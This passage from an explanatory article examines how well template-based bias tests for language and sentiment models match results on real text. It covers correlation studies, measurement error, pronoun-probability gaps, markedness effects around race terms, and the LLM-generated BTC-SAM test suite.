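To check these templates against real text, the researchers took four existing datasets and replaced the name in each sentence with a placeholder. They generated a matching set of templates for each dataset, put the same names into both, and correlated the bias scores. The table summarises the results for seven models, each tested in English, Russian and Chinese, so every row covers 21 correlations.

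| Real sentences | Names swapped | Number of sentences | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Politicians | 500 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| News articles | Political parties | 500 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tweets | Politicians | 593 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Financial news | Companies | 383 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Fact-checked statements | News sources | 1,200 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

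The main text covers only two versions of Llama 3, for which the lowest correlation is 0.74. The appendix adds five models, for which the lowest is 0.57. Still, 87 of the 105 correlations are at least 0.80. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that model-written sentences are a reliable proxy for real ones.

However, GPT-5.1 rewrote some of the real sentences to remove clues about the original person or company, such as gender, geography or a specific policy. This makes the swaps cleaner, but it also removes some of what distinguishes real text from templates. GPT-5.1 also wrote the templates, so both sets contain text it generated. The article doesn't give separate correlations for the unedited sentences, which would show how much this matters.

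The model-written templates may also contain words from the real text. One of them mentions remarks by "Corriere della", a fragment of an Italian newspaper's name, which suggests that some of its keywords came from the news dataset. Templates that share a dataset's vocabulary should predict results on that dataset better than templates written without it.

### Why the correlations differ so much

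Variety probably explains part of the difference. Seshadri and colleagues found that rewording a single template often changes the measured bias, but such effects mostly cancel out across 1,000 separately written sentences. But more sentences alone are not enough. The toxicity set in Quiroga and colleagues' study has 864 contexts, six times as many as the Equity Evaluation Corpus, yet its worst result was lower than that corpus's.

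The groups also differ. Elbouanani and colleagues used well-known people and organisations. Language models have learned a great deal about these, whereas a common Polish or Moroccan first name has a much weaker reputation. In their main audit, Donald Trump's score was 0.87 standard deviations below the average for politicians, and Jacinda Ardern's was 0.55 above it. A few extreme scores like these can produce a high correlation even if the two tests disagree about everyone in between.

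When the true differences are small, random error can hide them. If two tests measure the same thing with equally large independent errors, their expected correlation is roughly

V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true differences between groups and E is the variance of the error in each test. With 475 tweets and the standard deviation of 0.10 assumed in earlier examples, the error in a country's average is about 0.005. The next table shows what this does to two tests that would agree perfectly without error.

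| Standard deviation of true differences | Standard deviation of error | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

The expected correlation ranges from 0.50 to 0.99, even though the tests are equally good in every row. A correlation of 0.49 may therefore mean that the templates measure the wrong thing, or that the countries hardly differ. Splitting the found sentences at random into two halves would help distinguish these explanations. If the halves correlate poorly with each other, no template set is likely to match them closely.

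Elbouanani and colleagues did not test swaps between men and women or between names associated with different races. Their results are good evidence that varied templates can rank famous names in much the same order as edited real sentences, but weak evidence about the small gender and race gaps that most template sets are meant to measure.

### The ranking can be right when the size is wrong

Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that templates give the right size of bias. Suppose a system scores the same sentence with three different names, once in a template and once in a real message:

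| Name | Template score | Real message score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the gap between A and C is 0.02 in the template and 0.40 in the real message. A developer who tolerates gaps of up to 0.05 would approve the system based on the template.

For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues subtract the average score over all names and divide by the standard deviation before they calculate the correlation. This removes the size of the differences between names, so both columns of the table become the same three numbers (-1.22, 0 and 1.22). Their correlations therefore can't show whether templates understate or overstate bias.

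Templates can show smaller or larger gender gaps than more natural sentences. In Kadan and colleagues' study, swapping the gender changed the scores about four times as much in crowd-written pairs as in the larger template set. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) had earlier found larger gaps in templates, in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*. They compared the probabilities that four versions of GPT-2 gave to "he" and "she" as the next word after short templates, such as "The tailor said that", and after prompts shortened from Wikipedia sentences about 893 occupations, such as "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where".

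The average gap between the two probabilities was 0.14 to 0.18 for the templates and 0.04 to 0.06 for the Wikipedia sentences. When the researchers replaced the occupation with "person", 56% to 77% of the template gap remained, depending on the model. A tester who took the whole gap as evidence of stereotypes about occupations would therefore mostly be measuring GPT-2's general preference for "he".

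The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the gap also depends on how likely any pronoun is to come next. "He" was about twice as likely as "she" after both "The [occupation] wanted that" and "The [occupation] whispered that", but the gap was 0.006 after the first and 0.087 after the second. Pronouns may be less likely after the Wikipedia prompts, which often end in "where". This is hard to check because the study gives ratios only for the templates. Alnegheimish and colleagues warn against assuming that one kind of test is more accurate.

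Predicting the next word is a different task from recognising an emotion, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that a tester can't estimate the bias in real text by multiplying a template result by a fixed factor.

### Naming a group that writers leave unstated

A template can also create a difference that ordinary text wouldn't produce. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) tested sentiment models on three template sets that explicitly state a person's race. They compared six groups by how often a model mislabeled positive or neutral sentences as negative, and how often it mislabeled negative or neutral sentences as positive.

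The models were unexpectedly biased against sentences containing the word "White". On one set, most of the models the researchers trained for sentiment analysis mislabeled these sentences as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them mislabeled the sentences as positive less often. The pattern often resembled the one for African Americans. It was weaker on the other two sets, but it also appeared when the researchers asked language models for the sentiment without training them on the task.

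Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really biased against white people. They suspect the apparent bias comes from the habit of leaving majority groups unstated, which linguists study as markedness. English-language writers often specify that a president is Black, but rarely that one is white. Models are therefore trained on few sentences like "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", and may make more errors on them because the wording is unusual.

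A template test can miss a real bias when writers mention race for some groups more than others. Suppose a system wrongly calls 10% of neutral sentences negative when they don't mention race, and 14% when they contain either "Black" or "White". A test that compares sentences differing only in those two words finds no difference. But if customers mention that someone is Black and leave white people's race unstated, the system will wrongly call 14% of neutral messages about Black people negative, and 10% of those about white people.

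The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Heterosexual people, whose sexuality writers also usually leave unstated, showed a similar pattern, and so did men, though less consistently. The researchers accept that they haven't tested the cause itself, which would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often.

Another possible cause is that models associate "White heritage" with white nationalism, so the swap changes the meaning of "It was a splendid show of White heritage". That can't explain the cartoonist sentence. The group sizes also suggest that the researchers used only one term for white people, compared with two for African Americans and three for American Indians, so if a model scored the word "White" unusually, the whole group would be affected.

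Sentences that don't come from templates can also have this problem. The cartoonist sentence is one that Alnegheimish and colleagues collected from Wikipedia, with a race added. Crowd-written pairs can have the problem too, including the ones about "European American people" that Kadan and colleagues used. The first names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus largely avoid it, because a name like "Katie" suggests a race without stating it.

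Newer models may be less affected. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of false negative labels averaged 21 percentage points for a version of Llama 2 and 2 points for Llama 3, released in 2024. A tester can check any model by adding a version of the sentence that doesn't mention race, such as "a cartoonist" alongside "a White cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist". If only the version without race scores differently, the mention of race is probably the cause. That version isn't a perfect stand-in for white people, though, because "a cartoonist" can be of any race.

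### Letting a language model write the whole test

Quiroga and colleagues started from existing templates, which limits the situations their sentences can describe. BTC-SAM, the system that Kardkovács and colleagues built to test sentiment models, needs only the type of bias and the names of the groups. A language model does the rest:

1. It lists concepts that people associate with each group through stereotypes, such as "leader" for "he" and "nurturer" for "she".
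2. It writes sentences about those concepts.
3. It rewrites each sentence for the other groups.
4. It produces further versions with different words, different grammar or new topics, and rewrites these for the other groups too.

The language models tended to write positive sentences, so the researchers told them to reverse the sentiment in half of the reworded versions.

The version that used ChatGPT produced 5,898 test cases with 5,693 distinct words and symbols, compared with 135 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Its sentences average 22 words instead of seven. On average, a model failed about 118 of the original test cases, plus 51 versions with new wording and 8 with new grammar whose originals it had passed. Some of these extra failures come from testing more versions of each sentence. A score difference of 0.19 passes under the study's rule and one of 0.21 fails, so some rewordings will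 fail by chance.

The next table shows the share of cases that the 14 sentiment models failed, on average.

| Type of bias | Versions per case in BTC-SAM | Equity Evaluation Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | BTC-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 4.7% | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| Race | 5 | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.2% |
| Nationality | 5 | – | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| Religion | 4 | – | 12.2% | 17.0% |
| Disability | 4 | – | 31.4% | 20.5% |
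| Sexual orientation | 4 | – | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Age | 3 | – | 13.1% | 11.0% |

For gender, the failure rate is about one percentage point higher on BTC-SAM than on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Only this row allows a fair comparison, because every gender case has two versions. A case fails if any two of its versions get different results, so a case with five versions has ten pairs that could differ instead of one. This can make BTC-SAM seem to find more bias. CrowS-Pairs has higher failure rates, but many of its pairs are faulty, so those rates don't show that it is a better test.

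The generated sentences have similar faults. Automatic checks removed 1,279 cases, about 18%, and two of the researchers then removed another 635 by hand. Some sentences used "straight" to mean "directly" in a test about sexual orientation. In others, the language model changed other details along with the group. It wrote about a Christian athlete at a basketball tournament, a Jewish one at the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim one at a kabaddi tournament. When it replaced Latino people with white people in a story about salsa dancing, it also changed the setting to an "American club".

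Rewording a sentence can also change the group it mentions. In one of the study's examples, "The Asian engineer won the prestigious award" became "The Eastern technician secured the esteemed prize". "Eastern" is not a normal term for an Asian person, and a technician is not an engineer, so a different result for the second sentence might come from these changes in meaning rather than the rewording itself.

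Kardkovács and colleagues found that BTC-SAM and the older test sets broadly agree on which models are most prone to bias. This helps in choosing between models, but they didn't compare these results with results on real-world sentences. BTC-SAM builds its sentences around stereotypes, as the CrowS-Pairs contributors did, so an 11% failure rate on those sentences doesn't mean that a system will treat people differently in 11% of ordinary customer messages.
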